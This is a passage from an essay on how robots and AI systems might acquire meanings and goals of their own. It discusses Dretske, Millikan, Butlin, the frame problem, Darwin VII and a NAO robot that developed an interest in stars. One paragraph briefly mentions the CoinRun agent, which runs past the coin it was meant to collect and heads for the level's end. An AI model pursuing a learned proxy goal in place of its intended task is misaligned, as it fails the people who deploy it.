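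On this account, the robot that began to single out stars after it encountered a brightly coloured one could have a state that is about stars in its own right, because experience gave that state its influence. Its preference for colour would still have an assigned function. However, the three steps only explain how a state can be about things that are present. A goal is usually about something that has not happened yet and may never happen. Dennett and Haugeland note that a person can want a two-ton diamond even though none exists, and that she doesn't want the *idea* of one, because she already has that. The outcome a robot pursues cannot have caused the state that is about it, so an account of goals needs more than the account of the bird's visual state.

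### Objections, and Millikan's alternative

Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be mistaken. For a robot that learns throughout its life, the first period would never end. Dretske's account can still work if functions form gradually, so that a response to a red bead is hardly an error on the first day but clearly an error after a thousand pellets.

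It is harder to say exactly what the bird's state has come to indicate. If every small red thing in its cage has been a pellet, its training fits "red pellet", "small red thing" and "food" equally well. Dennett argued that the bird's history does not determine which description is correct, just as the detector's construction does not determine whether it detects quarters or quarter-balboas. Similarly, we might not be able to say whether the star robot's new interest is in stars or in pointed shapes. An experimenter can show it other pointed shapes and see what it does, but its response may not reveal what the interest was in before the test, because its earlier learning may have left that undetermined.

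Dennett also asked why only learning should count. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest before it can have learned what this achieves. If trial and error within a lifetime can give a state its function, trial and error over many generations should too. Dretske stood by his view and denied that any beliefs or concepts are innate.

Ruth Millikan based functions on selection. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping, rather than the sound of its beating, explains why hearts spread. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference paper, gives the standard example of how this applies to content. If a certain brain activity helped ancestral frogs multiply by carrying information about flies, then the same activity in frogs today has the function of carrying that information, and so it represents flies. A frog that snaps at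 a lead pellet has therefore made a mistake, even if it has never encountered a fly.

Millikan's account fits the cuckoo better than Dretske's does, but it makes a robot less independent of people. Robots don't usually multiply by feeding themselves; people choose which models to build again, and they do so for human purposes. The detector in Panama got its function the same way, and Dennett cites Millikan's theory in explaining that case. So a function can come from selection and still depend on what people want. Dretske's learned functions can avoid this dependence, since nobody has to choose which connections the robot forms through experience.

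Both accounts imply that something completely new has no function yet. *Rethinking Biological Functions* objects that a new trait can help a bacterium survive before any selection has taken place. Likewise, if a robot's new state happened to lead it to a charger on the first day, the state would not be about chargers under either account. That seems right for a single lucky turn, but less so once the robot relies on the state to plan its route.

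### Labels and rewards

Butlin tests Dretske's conditions on AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In training, the network received a photograph and gave a probability for each category, and an algorithm then adjusted its connections to make the correct label more likely next time. Eventually, some pattern of activity occurred when the network received photographs of pandas and caused it to answer "panda". The pattern indicates pandas, and training gave it control over the answer because it indicates them. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions.

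People chose the labels, however. If they had labelled every red panda as a panda, the network would have been correct by their standard to do the same. In this respect AlexNet resembles the coin detector more than the bird, whose pellets tasted good to it whatever anyone called them. But the labellers did not fully control the result. If every panda in the photographs had been sitting in bamboo, training might have recruited a pattern that indicated bamboo, although nobody intended that.

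Butlin objects instead that AlexNet isn't pursuing anything, though Dretske meant his conditions to identify agents. Its answers don't affect which photograph comes next, and its training only improves each answer separately. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system receives a score instead of the right answer, and its actions affect the situations it faces later. Butlin's example is a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels and the score. To play well, it has to take some actions that earn no points themselves.

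Suppose that in one game a key earns no points, but the door it unlocks earns 10 and ends the game. The program keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error:

error = *R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the action that looks best there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In this example, γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and the program corrects half of each error. When it first opens the door, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, it receives no reward, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Its estimate for picking up the key therefore rises to 2.25, and the program now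 favours picking up the key because that leads to opening the door.

Butlin calls behaviour of this kind instrumental and proposes that a system is an agent if it has learned some of its behaviour through a process sensitive to such effects. He uses this to distinguish functions from goals. Parts of a system have functions when selection or learning has preserved them for their effects. A heart, for example, can perform its function well or badly, but it has no goal. A system as a whole has a goal when it has learned to choose sequences of actions for the reward they bring over time.

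Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. A damaged gas hose may go on leaking because the fumes overcome everyone who comes to mend it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin follows Nicholas Shea, who limits the sources of functions to a few kinds of process, including natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to an organism's own persistence.

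This supplies some of what Dretske's three steps left out, because it explains how behaviour can be directed at an outcome that has not happened yet. But the goal it attributes to the Atari program is greater reward, and the designers decided what would earn reward. The program can have that goal in its own right, in the sense that nobody has to interpret it as having one, even if the goal was designed. The key is at most a new subgoal. Butlin adds that he isn't describing what it is to have a goal in mind. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* makes the stronger claim that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of a form of acting for reasons.

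### A robot taught by its maker

Cohen and Beal (1999), in *Natural Semantics for a Mobile Robot*, thought that reinforcement learning could give machines meanings of their own, but complained that researchers rarely let this happen. They observed that researchers adjust the reward signal and the description of the environment until the system gives the desired outputs, so the system learns the meanings the researchers had in mind.

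The meaning a robot acquires from a teacher is not always borrowed. Suppose a teacher rewards a robot for going to a red ball, and the ball always lies on a blue mat. The robot may learn to go to the mat. On Dretske's account, the internal state that came to control its movement is then about the mat, whatever the teacher intended, because the state indicated the mat when learning gave it that control. If the teacher moves the ball around and the robot learns to follow it, the robot's state means what the teacher intended, but it still got that meaning from what it indicated during learning. Similarly, children learn the word "horse" from their parents, and we still consider their thoughts about horses their own. A teacher can, however, make a robot's meanings less independent by correcting everything it learns that she did not want.

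In practice it can be hard to tell what came from the robot and what came from its makers. Cohen and Litch (1999), in *What are contentful mental states*, compared Dretske's theory with results from their own mobile robots. They found the theory attractive in many ways, but concluded that it relies on a distinction between kinds of representation that researchers cannot maintain when studying real robots, and that it does not separate representations with different kinds of content.

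Related work by Cohen and others combines what designers supply with what a robot learns. Cohen and Beal gave a small wheeled robot, a Pioneer 1, a few programs for moving, turning and opening its gripper, and a drive to explore whatever it hadn't done recently or didn't recognise. The robot recorded about 40 sensor values ten times a second. Statistical procedures grouped similar stretches of the record, and some of the groups corresponded to events such as bumping into a wall or grasping a cup. The robot turned some of these patterns into steps for planning, and built a plan for what Cohen and Beal call "a goal of its own choosing". They admit that it had no concept of a wall, only a record of how its sensors reacted when it drove into one.

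Nobody told the robot to recognise collisions, but its makers chose the sensors, the basic movements, the drive and the way of comparing records. In one method that Cohen, Oates and colleagues describe in *Robot Baby 2001*, people even cut the record into episodes by hand before the program grouped them. Cohen and colleagues write that we cannot draw sharp lines between what a person or machine learns, what it is told and what is innate. They say Dretske's requirement that functions come from learning is contentious.

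They also warn against crediting the machine with too much understanding. A program may find that *y* rises with *x*, but only the people using it know that *x* is the temperature and *y* is ice-cream sales. There is a better case that the robot's patterns mean something to the robot, because it acts on them. It planned to reach situations in which its own actions would work, rather than ones an engineer had specified.

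These findings don't refute Dretske, since a distinction can be real even when it is hard to apply. But they count against asking whether a whole representation is learned or assigned. The robot's pattern for a collision covers collisions because of what happened to the robot, but what a person did with the record determined where the pattern begins and ends.

### The copied robot

Theories that make content depend on history face an objection called Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical duplicate of a living person. The duplicate walks, talks and seems to recognise friends. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the common intuition that the duplicate's states must be about things, and names the theories of Millikan, Dretske, David Papineau and Karen Neander as targets of the objection. Buckner, in *Forward-Looking Content*, calls such theories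 "backward-looking" because of their reliance on history. Butlin accepts that the duplicate would not immediately be an agent.

Swampman is hypothetical, but engineers can easily copy a robot. Suppose a company lets one robot develop for a year and then loads its memory into a thousand new bodies. Any experiment on the original will give the same result on a copy. On a strict reading of Dretske, the original's states are about chargers and staircases, but a copy's states aren't about anything until it has learned something itself. It is hard to believe that only the original's states are about the charger when both robots are heading towards it.

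Unlike Swampman, whose resemblance to the original is a coincidence, the copied robot has its connections because the original learned them, and the original learned them because its states indicated chargers. On Millikan's account, this can count as reproduction, so that the copy inherits its functions as an animal inherits the function of its heart. Dretske could say something similar if he dropped the requirement that the learning take place in the same body. The copy's states could then be about chargers without anyone assigning them that meaning, although they would come from another robot's experience.

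Butlin's view can probably allow this too. He holds that a system remains an agent after its training has stopped, because its behaviour still results from the right kind of learning. The same reasoning seems to apply to a copy. But he does not count a program as an agent if it was trained by supervised learning to imitate a reinforcement learner's choices. Even if the program behaves exactly like the reinforcement learner, its training took no account of what those choices led to.

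So a copy and an imitator could respond identically to every test, even though only the copy would have goals. This difference doesn't help predict what the machines will do as long as they keep behaving alike, but it matters more for explaining their behavior. The copy heads for the charger because doing so led to reward in the original, while the imitator heads there because the original did.

### Meaning from present use

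*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, rejects training history as the source of meaning in AI systems. Other philosophers, including Goldstein and Levinstein in 2024, had argued that training plays the role of natural selection, so that a network's states represent whatever training selected them to carry information about. The paper instead proposes "deployment functions", on which a system has the function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only taught it to predict the next word.

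According to the paper, a part of a neural network gets its function from what it contributes to the job people use the network for. One obvious objection is that engineers don't know what most parts of a network do, so their intentions cannot give those parts functions. The paper's counterexample is Roman concrete. The Romans wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and theirs did because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but the minerals still had the function of forming them, because doing so served the Romans' purpose. If a part of a network is supposed to carry information about something and fails, it malfunctions and misrepresents that thing.

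History-based functions also allow for malfunction and misrepresentation. The paper argues for deployment functions on the grounds that they suit researchers who study the insides of AI systems, since these researchers mostly want to predict failures and improve performance in present use. If this is right, an AI system's states get their meaning much as the coin detector's did in Panama, and a new use could change that meaning without any retraining.

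But researchers who study failures also need to know what training produced. Suppose someone deploys the CoinRun program that ran past its coin, and wants it to collect coins. We can tell from its deployment function that it has failed, but we need its training history to explain why it heads for the end of the level. A developmental robot is a harder case for the proposal, because its designers may not know what tasks it will have. If they don't, the only function they have given it is "to develop", which is too vague to settle whether one of its states is about a ball or a mat.

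## How events come to matter to a system

A robot in a kitchen may have internal states about cups, spoons, the hum of the fridge and the pattern of the floor tiles. Most of these things make no difference to what it is doing. For the robot to develop a goal about one of them, that thing presumably has to start mattering to it.

An event is *relevant* to a system when it matters for what the system is doing or needs. Relevance differs from *salience*, which is how much something stands out from its surroundings. A flashing shop sign is salient to a driver but usually irrelevant, while a faint smell of petrol in the car is relevant although it hardly stands out. Relevance also differs from *information*, which is whatever reduces uncertainty. The number plates of oncoming cars carry plenty of information, since the driver could not have guessed them, but she has no use for it.

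Roboticists sometimes treat salience and relevance as the same thing. *Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks* describes robots whose vision system directed attention to places "according to their behavioral relevance or saliency", which it computed from colour alone. The researchers gave each of four colours a weight. For two of the robots, red had a weight of 1 and the others 0, so red things stood out, but the weights did not depend on whether a red thing helped or hindered the robots.

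What is relevant to a system depends on both the system and its surroundings. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, compare a porpoise with a paramecium, a single-celled creature. At the paramecium's size, water behaves like syrup, and the creature has to drill its way through. The porpoise is hardly affected by this thickness but has to deal with how water flows around its body. What is relevant to a creature also changes with what it is doing, which has caused trouble for robot programmers.

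### The frame problem

Suppose a household robot has to make tea and stores what it knows as a list of sentences: the cup is in the cupboard, the cup is white, the teapot is on the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* uses an example of this kind. When the robot takes the cup out, it has to change the sentence about where the cup is. It should leave the sentence about the cup's colour alone, but logic does not guarantee that moving a cup leaves its colour unchanged. Its programmers can add a sentence stating that it does, called a frame axiom. Since most actions leave most things unchanged, a robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties to keep track of would need almost 100,000 of these sentences.

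This was the original frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Researchers have more or less solved it with a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence that they have changed. But the rule is safe only once the robot knows what its action has changed, including, for example, that a spoon resting in the cup has moved with it.

The robot could check every sentence it has stored, but this would take far too long if it knew as much as a person does. Alternatively, it could update only the sentences about the cup and the cupboard and ignore any spoon, because its task doesn't involve one. Drew McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy. It fails if the spoon falls on the floor, because the robot doesn't update its sentences about the spoon. Fodor compared the robot's difficulty to Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking.

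Which effects of an action are relevant to a robot depends on its task. Taking a cup out of a cupboard matters when the robot is making tea because it can now fill the cup, and when it is cleaning the cupboard because the movement exposes a patch of shelf. Programmers could write a rule for each task, so that the robot attends to the insides of cups when it makes tea and to surfaces when it cleans. But if it finds mould in the cup while making tea, it needs another rule for deciding whether the tea-making rule or the cleaning rule now applies, and then another for deciding when to use that one.

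*Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*, in Physics World, describes an exchange between the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and researchers who represented everyday situations as "frames", or sets of expected facts. The researchers proposed to deal with whatever a frame left out by putting another frame around it. Dreyfus replied in 1972 that the program would need yet another frame to recognise when to use the new one. He thought this regress showed that the whole approach was mistaken.

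Dreyfus blamed the problem partly on the assumption that representations guide all intelligent behaviour, as Wheeler (2008) explains in *Cognition in Context*. A robot that starts with a list of neutral facts has to work out which of them matter. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus thought that people can see what matters because they have a background familiarity with how things behave. He was not satisfied with robots that simply react to their surroundings, such as Rodney Brooks's, because they responded to fixed features and not to changes in what those features meant. He preferred Walter Freeman's account of the brain, in which past experience shapes the patterns of activity that the brain tends to settle into, and these patterns carry the significance of things.

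McDermott answered that people also overlook consequences, as novice chess players do, so we should not expect a robot to foresee all of them. Fodor accepted that people have limits but thought this left the main question open. A robot that considers only twenty facts still needs some way to choose them. Faster searching would not remove this need. In a fraction of a second, a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but somebody has to realise that bananas and mandolins are worth looking up.

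Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, wrote that philosophers had attached the name "frame problem" to objections that resemble the original only superficially, and Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, distinguished six versions. For a developing robot, the important version is the one about relevance. Dreyfus's praise for Freeman suggests that one way to deal with it is to let experience determine what matters instead of writing more rules.

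### Learning what matters

Engineers have built machines that learn what matters, starting from an innate value signal. In neurorobotics, where researchers control robots with simulated nervous systems, the part that produces this signal is called a value system. *Value and reward based learning in neurorobots* (Krichmar and Röhrbein, 2013) describes it as a "basic assumption of what is good and bad for an agent".

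The innate signal might respond only to collisions and a full battery, but learning then extends it. Events that regularly precede or accompany a good or bad event take on some of its value, and the robot starts to attend to them, approach them or avoid them. Events that precede those events can then gain value too. The system thus develops a learned relevance signal, which measures how much an event matters to it and comes from experience, not from the designers. The star robot also had such a signal.

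A common way to do this mathematically is temporal-difference learning. It works much like the method by which the Atari program learned to value a key, except that it estimates the value of situations instead of actions:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the robot's estimate of how much good or bad will follow from situation *s*. When the robot moves to the next situation, *s*′, it receives the innate signal *r*. The number γ and the error (the part in square brackets) work as they did for the Atari program. The robot adjusts its estimate by a fraction α of each error.

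Suppose the makers of the tea robot give it a signal of −10 whenever it drops a cup and 0 at all other times. A cup that is about to fall first rattles on the tray and then tilts. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.8, and let both estimates start at 0. The first time a cup falls, the rattle gains no value, because the tilt that follows it has none yet. The tilt goes to 0 + 0.5 × (−10 − 0) = −5. The second time, the rattle leads to a situation that already has a value, so its own estimate becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0.8 × −5 − 0) = −2. If every rattle leads to a fall, the estimates develop like this:

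| Cups dropped | Value of the tilt | Value of the rattle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | −7.5 | −2 |
| 3 | −8.75 | −4 |
| Many | close to −10 | close to −8 |

Nobody told the robot that rattling is bad. The sound of a door banging just before one of the falls might also gain a negative value, but it would lose that value as the door banged many more times and nothing fell. The robot can therefore learn which sounds matter when it is carrying a tray, without needing a rule that lists them or another for when to apply the list.

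### Darwin VII

The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman and his group built a series of robots with simulated brains and named them after Charles Darwin, because the brains learned by selecting among many different circuits. *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007) describes one called Darwin VII, a wheeled base with a camera, two microphones and a gripper. Its simulated brain had about 20,000 units and 450,000 connections, and ran on a group of computers linked to the robot by radio.

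Darwin VII moved around an enclosure containing metal blocks, some with stripes on top and some with blobs. It "tasted" a block by gripping it and measuring how well the metal conducted electricity. The striped blocks conducted well, which counted as a good taste, and the blobbed ones conducted poorly, which counted as bad. The researchers chose this pairing arbitrarily. The two kinds of block also emitted tones of different pitch.

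According to Edelman's supplementary material on the value system, the researchers gave the taste sensors fixed connections to a value area and to the areas that made the robot respond to a block as attractive or unpleasant. The connections from sight and hearing to the same areas could change. At first only taste was strong enough to trigger a response, so the robot picked up both kinds of block equally often. Whenever it tasted one, the value area became active, and over the next two seconds or so this activity affected how much the connections in the visual, auditory and motor pathways changed. As a result, the sight of stripes gradually came to trigger the response that only a good taste had triggered before.

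The researchers trained seven versions of Darwin VII with the same body and overall brain layout but different random initial connections. After encountering ten blocks of each kind, the robots responded correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. They kept picking up striped blocks and backed away from blobbed ones without tasting them. Stripes produced a different pattern of activity in each robot's higher visual area because the pattern depended on that robot's own history.

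After training, the sight of a striped block also activated the robot's value responses, before the robot gripped the block. A learned cue could thus serve some of the functions of the innate signal, and in principle it could give value to whatever regularly came before it.

### Whether learned value is relevance for the robot

The stripes changed what Darwin VII did, but it is less clear that they mattered *to Darwin VII*, because the taste they predicted neither helped nor harmed it. A block that conducted well did not charge its battery or protect it from damage. If the researchers had made poor conductivity the good taste, the robot would have learned to collect blobs instead and been no better or worse off. An animal that came to like the taste of poison and dislike the taste of food, by contrast, would soon die. *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* recommends a value system that reflects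 what is good and bad for the robot's own "health and well-being", which Darwin VII lacked. Some philosophers go further and hold that nothing can matter to a system unless its survival is at stake.

In temporal-difference learning, the learned values explicitly depend on the designers' signal because they are forecasts of it. Suppose the makers of the tea robot switch off the penalty for dropped cups after the values have settled at −10 for the tilt and −8 for the rattle. After three more falls, the tilt's value is −1.25 and the rattle's is −4, and both continue towards 0. The rattle mattered only as a sign of the penalty, so avoiding it was at most a subgoal, in the terms used for the dog and its bone. Edelman's group made a comparable change to Darwin VII when they switched which pattern went with which taste, and the robot learned the new pairing.

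A system may stay interested in something after the reward is gone without having become attached to it. In another experiment by the group, a robot called Darwin X learned to find a hidden platform that it could detect only when directly over it. Detecting the platform activated its value system. When the researchers took the platform away, the robot concentrated its search on the place where it had been. A simpler explanation than attachment to the place is that the robot had not yet learned that the platform was gone.

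A cautious robot might never learn that a penalty has been removed. If the tea robot puts down its tray at every rattle, no cup falls, so it never discovers that its makers have removed the penalty for dropped cups. It could go on avoiding rattles for years because it still expects the penalty. So anyone who wants to show that a robot has a new final goal has to make sure it has had the chance to learn that the original reason is gone.

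However, a learned value can be a forecast and still reflect something that matters. A child who has had painful injections may come to fear the doctor's waiting room. Her fear is a forecast of pain and would probably fade if the injections stopped, but until then the waiting room matters to her because the pain does. Learning can make one event matter because of its link to another, but it cannot make the innate signal it started from matter. The disagreement about Darwin VII is therefore mainly about whether a good taste mattered to it, which better learning would not settle.

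Learned value also leaves part of the frame problem unsolved. The exposed shelf matters when the robot is cleaning and not when it is making tea, so the robot cannot rely on a single value for "shelf exposed". It can learn separate values if its description of the situation includes the task, but something has to determine what goes into the description. Just twenty yes-or-no features produce more than a million possible situations, and the robot will never encounter most of them. A neural network can generalise from similar situations, but then it has to learn which similarities matter. Darwin VII's designers made this much easier by giving it visual units that responded to blobs and to short horizontal or vertical lines, and then giving it blocks with blobs or stripes on them.

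### Relevance realisation

Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) built a theory around this problem in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*. They use "relevance realization" for the process by which a creature picks out what is relevant, and argue that cognitive science keeps running into the need to explain it.

As Jaeger and colleagues summarise the theory, the things that are relevant in different situations have no property in common, so we cannot define relevance once and for all. The same is true of fitness in biology, since thick fur helps an animal in the Arctic but harms it in the desert. Biologists can still explain how natural selection produces animals that fit their surroundings, and a similar explanation might exist for how a creature keeps adjusting what it attends to.

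Vervaeke and colleagues proposed *opponent processing* as the explanation, in which a creature plays competing strategies against each other and keeps changing how much it relies on each. The tea robot would face one such conflict between concentrating on the cup it is filling and looking around in case the cat is about to jump on the table, and another between keeping to a method that works and trying a new one. No fixed balance is right for every situation, so the robot has to keep adjusting according to how things are going.

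This sounds like something an engineer could program. Yet Vervaeke is also one of the five authors of *Naturalizing relevance realization*, which concludes that no algorithm can capture the process completely. Jaeger and colleagues consider the 2012 theory still too computational, and object that it takes the creature's goals for granted. Their main argument has five premises:

1. Organisms live in a "large world", where most problems are poorly defined and nobody can list in advance everything that might matter.
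2. An algorithm operates in a "small world", where the symbols and rules it starts with have already defined every problem.
3. Before an organism can apply any rule, it has to turn a poorly defined problem into a well-defined one by picking out what is relevant.
4. No algorithm can do this completely. It cannot search a list that nobody can write, or look for a property that all relevant things share. And if it searches for the right way to define the problem, that search is another problem that needs defining.
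5. Organisms do pick out what is relevant.

They conclude that relevance realisation is not an algorithmic process.

The second premise fits a chess program better than it fits a robot. A robot's program has a fixed set of instructions, but the robot is in the kitchen, where a cat may walk in front of it even if nobody planned for that. Jaeger and colleagues consider machines that learn, but reply that a programmer still supplies the framework, if only indirectly. However, an animal also inherits senses and ways of learning that it did not choose. Current language models can usually tell that a spoon moves with the cup it is in, although nobody wrote them a rule for this.

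The regress in the fourth premise starts only if the system has to *search* for a way to define its problem. The bacterium that Jaeger and colleagues use as an example doesn't have to. It swims towards nutrients and away from toxins out of a habit that evolution gave it, and they count this as a basic form of relevance realisation. If an inherited habit can stop the regress for a bacterium, it is hard to see why a learned habit could not do so for a robot. Similarly, natural selection produces fit organisms without a general definition of fitness, so a learning process may not need a general definition of relevance to find relevant things. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that evolution keeps creating new possibilities, while a program can only explore a space that somebody has defined in advance.

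The argument also has a gap between its fourth and fifth premises. The fourth is only that no algorithm can pick out what is relevant *completely*. Organisms don't do so completely either, since they often overlook things that matter to them. The fifth premise can therefore mean only that organisms do it well enough to get by, and the fourth does not rule out an algorithm that does the same. Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion with Gödel's proof that any sufficiently complicated formal system leaves some truths unprovable. That comparison may show that no creature can write down a complete theory of its world, but it does not follow that the creature itself works in a way no algorithm could.

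Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can imitate and approximate relevance realisation. A robot that coped well in any kitchen would therefore not refute their argument, but this also means the argument gives us little reason to expect robots to cope badly.

They also have another argument, which better explains why they treat the bacterium and the robot differently. They hold that things can be relevant only to a system with goals of its own, and that organisms have such goals because they must keep producing themselves to stay alive. In their view, machines have only the purposes that people impose on them. They write that algorithms "never even encounter" the problem of relevance. This argument depends on where goals come from, regardless of what an algorithm can compute.

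If they are right, a developing robot cannot get its first goal of its own by learning what matters, because nothing can matter to it until it has such a goal. But Jaeger and colleagues describe how acting on one goal can give rise to others in an organism, because what it wants, what it can do and what its surroundings offer all keep changing one another. A robot could go through a similar process starting from a single crude preference, although its designers would have supplied that preference.

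## A robot that turned an instinct into a new interest

The star robot came from an attempt to build such a process, starting from the robot's preference for colour. Few researchers were attempting this. *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (2011) noted that many projects dealt with how to achieve a goal, and far fewer with how and why a machine should generate goals.

### Behaviour-based and motivation-based robots

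By 2005 companies were selling entertainment robots to families. In *From behaviour-based robots to motivation-based robots*, Manzotti and Tagliasco (2005) argued that these products had created a new category, the motivation-based robot. They gave such a robot a phylogenetic part and an ontogenetic part, terms biologists use for what an animal inherits from its species and what develops during its own life.

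In their master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *A Cognitive Architecture Based on an Amygdala-Thalamo-Cortical Model for Developing New Goals*, Burrafato and Florio (2012) distinguish between behaviour-based robots, which only get better at reaching fixed goals, and motivation-based robots, which explore to find new ones. A behaviour-based toy dog might learn to go round the sofa to fetch its ball, while a motivation-based one might come to prefer the slipper it found there.

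Their own example is less helpful. A hungry infant screams until its mother feeds it, and later learns to reach for cutlery and bring food to its mouth. The infant has learned a new way to get food, but hunger still supplies the goal.

Manzotti and Moderato (2014), in *Intentional change, intrinsic motivations, and goal generation*, called an agent "teleologically open" if its goals are not settled in advance. Franchi and colleagues, who discuss their argument, stress that being motivated differs from developing new goals. For example, a robot with a built-in rule to seek novelty could follow that one rule indefinitely. They think an open agent needs a hierarchy of representations with no upper limit, in which new concepts and motivations can keep forming.

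### How the architecture works

Franchi and colleagues in Milan built their robot's program on the Intentional Distributed Robotic Architecture (IDRA), which they designed to model how people come to pursue goals not strictly needed for survival. Its parts correspond loosely to three areas of the brain: the cortex, which processes sensory input; the amygdala, which the researchers associate with innate reactions; and the thalamus, which they associate with choosing goals. They copied the connections between these areas but did not try to simulate the neurons.

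IDRA repeats one cycle of sensing and acting. In the star experiment, the program sends different information from each camera image to two modules. The *instinct module* receives only the colour saturation and sends the rest of the network the share of strongly coloured pixels, as a number from 0 to 1. It receives nothing back, so experience cannot change it. The *categoriser* receives a grey version of the image, with more detail in the centre than at the edges.

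The categoriser first simplifies the image by independent component analysis, a statistical method for separating mixed signals. If two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a mixture, and the method can recover the two voices by looking for parts that vary independently. Applied to 2,000 sample images from the robot's camera, it found up to 32 underlying patterns. The program can then describe any new image by how much of each pattern it contains, which reduces an image of 160 by 120 pixels from 19,200 numbers to at most 32.

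The next step, clustering, groups similar images together. If the new description is close enough to a category the robot already has, the program treats it as another example of that category. Otherwise it may create a new category, up to a limit of 128. For each category *i*, the module outputs an activation *y*ᵢ, which is near 1 when the current image closely resembles that category and near 0 when it does not.

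The *goal generator* gives every category a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and calculates

goal signal = the largest value of *y*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

Suppose the robot has three categories, with activations of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 and weights of 0.5, 1 and 1. The products are 0.45, 0.4 and 0.2, and the largest, 0.45, is the goal signal. IDRA passes on either the goal signal or the instinct signal, whichever is larger, and Burrafato and Florio call the result the relevant signal. The categoriser opens a new category only when the relevant signal is above a threshold (0.6 in the star experiment), and the motor system uses it as a measure of how well the robot is doing.

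*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) describes the reward function in ordinary reinforcement learning as fixed. IDRA's rewards instead change as it learns, so a view that earned nothing on the first day can earn a high score later, even though the instinct module still gives it 0.

### What the learning rule does

The weights change by a rule of the kind named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which connections grow stronger with use:

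new *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ + η(*hy*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ²)

Here η is the learning rate and *h* is a control signal, which Franchi and colleagues fixed at 1. They do not calculate how the weight grows over repeated updates, but it follows from the rule. If a category's activation is always 0.8, its weight starts at 0, and η is 0.1 (as in Burrafato and Florio's experiments), the first update adds 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to the weight. The second adds 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.08 × 0.64), or about 0.075. After *n* updates the weight is 1.25(1 − 0.936ⁿ), until it reaches its cap of 1.

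| Updates | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 1 (the cap) |

The robot's program raises the weight even faster. Burrafato and Florio's published code sets any weight above 0.8 to 1 permanently, so the weight in this example would jump to 1 at the 17th update.

The subtracted part of the rule is too weak to keep a weight below the cap of 1. With *h* at 1, the weight would settle only at 1/*y*, which is at least 1 because *y* is never more than 1. A weight also cannot fall, because *wy*² cannot exceed *y* when both *w* and *y* lie between 0 and 1. Even a category with an activation of 0.3 would have a weight above 0.8 after 31 updates. So every category that is active often enough ends up with a weight of 1, whether or not it has anything to do with colour.

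Once that has happened, the weights no longer distinguish one category from another, and the goal signal is just the highest activation. It measures how closely the present image resembles the closest match in the robot's memory. The robot is selective only because its memory holds just what the camera saw while the relevant signal was high. This fits the description by Franchi and colleagues, who write that the categoriser takes in only relevant inputs so that it learns only meaningful information, and who mention no other filter.

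### The boards of shapes

The star experiment used a NAO, a small humanoid robot made by Aldebaran Robotics. The robot faced a board on the wall and could turn its head from side to side and up and down. The experiment repeated one that Manzotti and Tagliasco had done with a movable camera, but used a more complex robot and the full architecture.

The researchers first showed the robot a board of black shapes, one of them a star. Its gaze wandered over the whole board, the instinct and goal signals stayed at or near 0, and the categoriser stored nothing. Next, they showed it a board with three stars in different bright colours. The robot's gaze gathered around the stars and the instinct signal rose, followed by the goal signal as the categoriser stored more categories. After about 1,000 cycles, all 128 categories were filled. Finally, the researchers brought back the board of black shapes,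 and the robot now looked mostly at the star. The instinct signal had dropped again, but the goal signal was high.

Franchi and colleagues conclude that the robot was now acting only on new goals, and had added an interest in shape to its innate interest in colour. The two signals are good evidence for part of this. They showed directly that the instinct module was not holding the robot's attention, whereas with an animal the researchers would have had to infer what was.

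It is less clear that the robot was looking *for* stars. Its head turned in a random direction at every step, and only the size of the turn depended on the relevant signal. In Burrafato and Florio's code, the typical turn is eight and a half times larger when the signal is 0 than when it is 1. So the robot stayed near a star roughly as woodlice collect under a damp log, by moving less once they are there. Its program did not calculate which way to turn to bring a star into view. Burrafato and Florio acknowledge this, and say they could have held the head still and moved figures in front of the camera by hand.

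Still, the robot's stored images come close to being goals in the sense of control theory, which an agent represents and which drive what it does. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, distinguishes such goals from effects that behaviour merely serves. The robot's head makes large turns when the view doesn't match the images and small ones when it does. The images therefore work like the set point of a thermostat that tries switches at random until the room is warm, except that they came from what the robot had seen, whereas a thermostat's owner chooses its set point.

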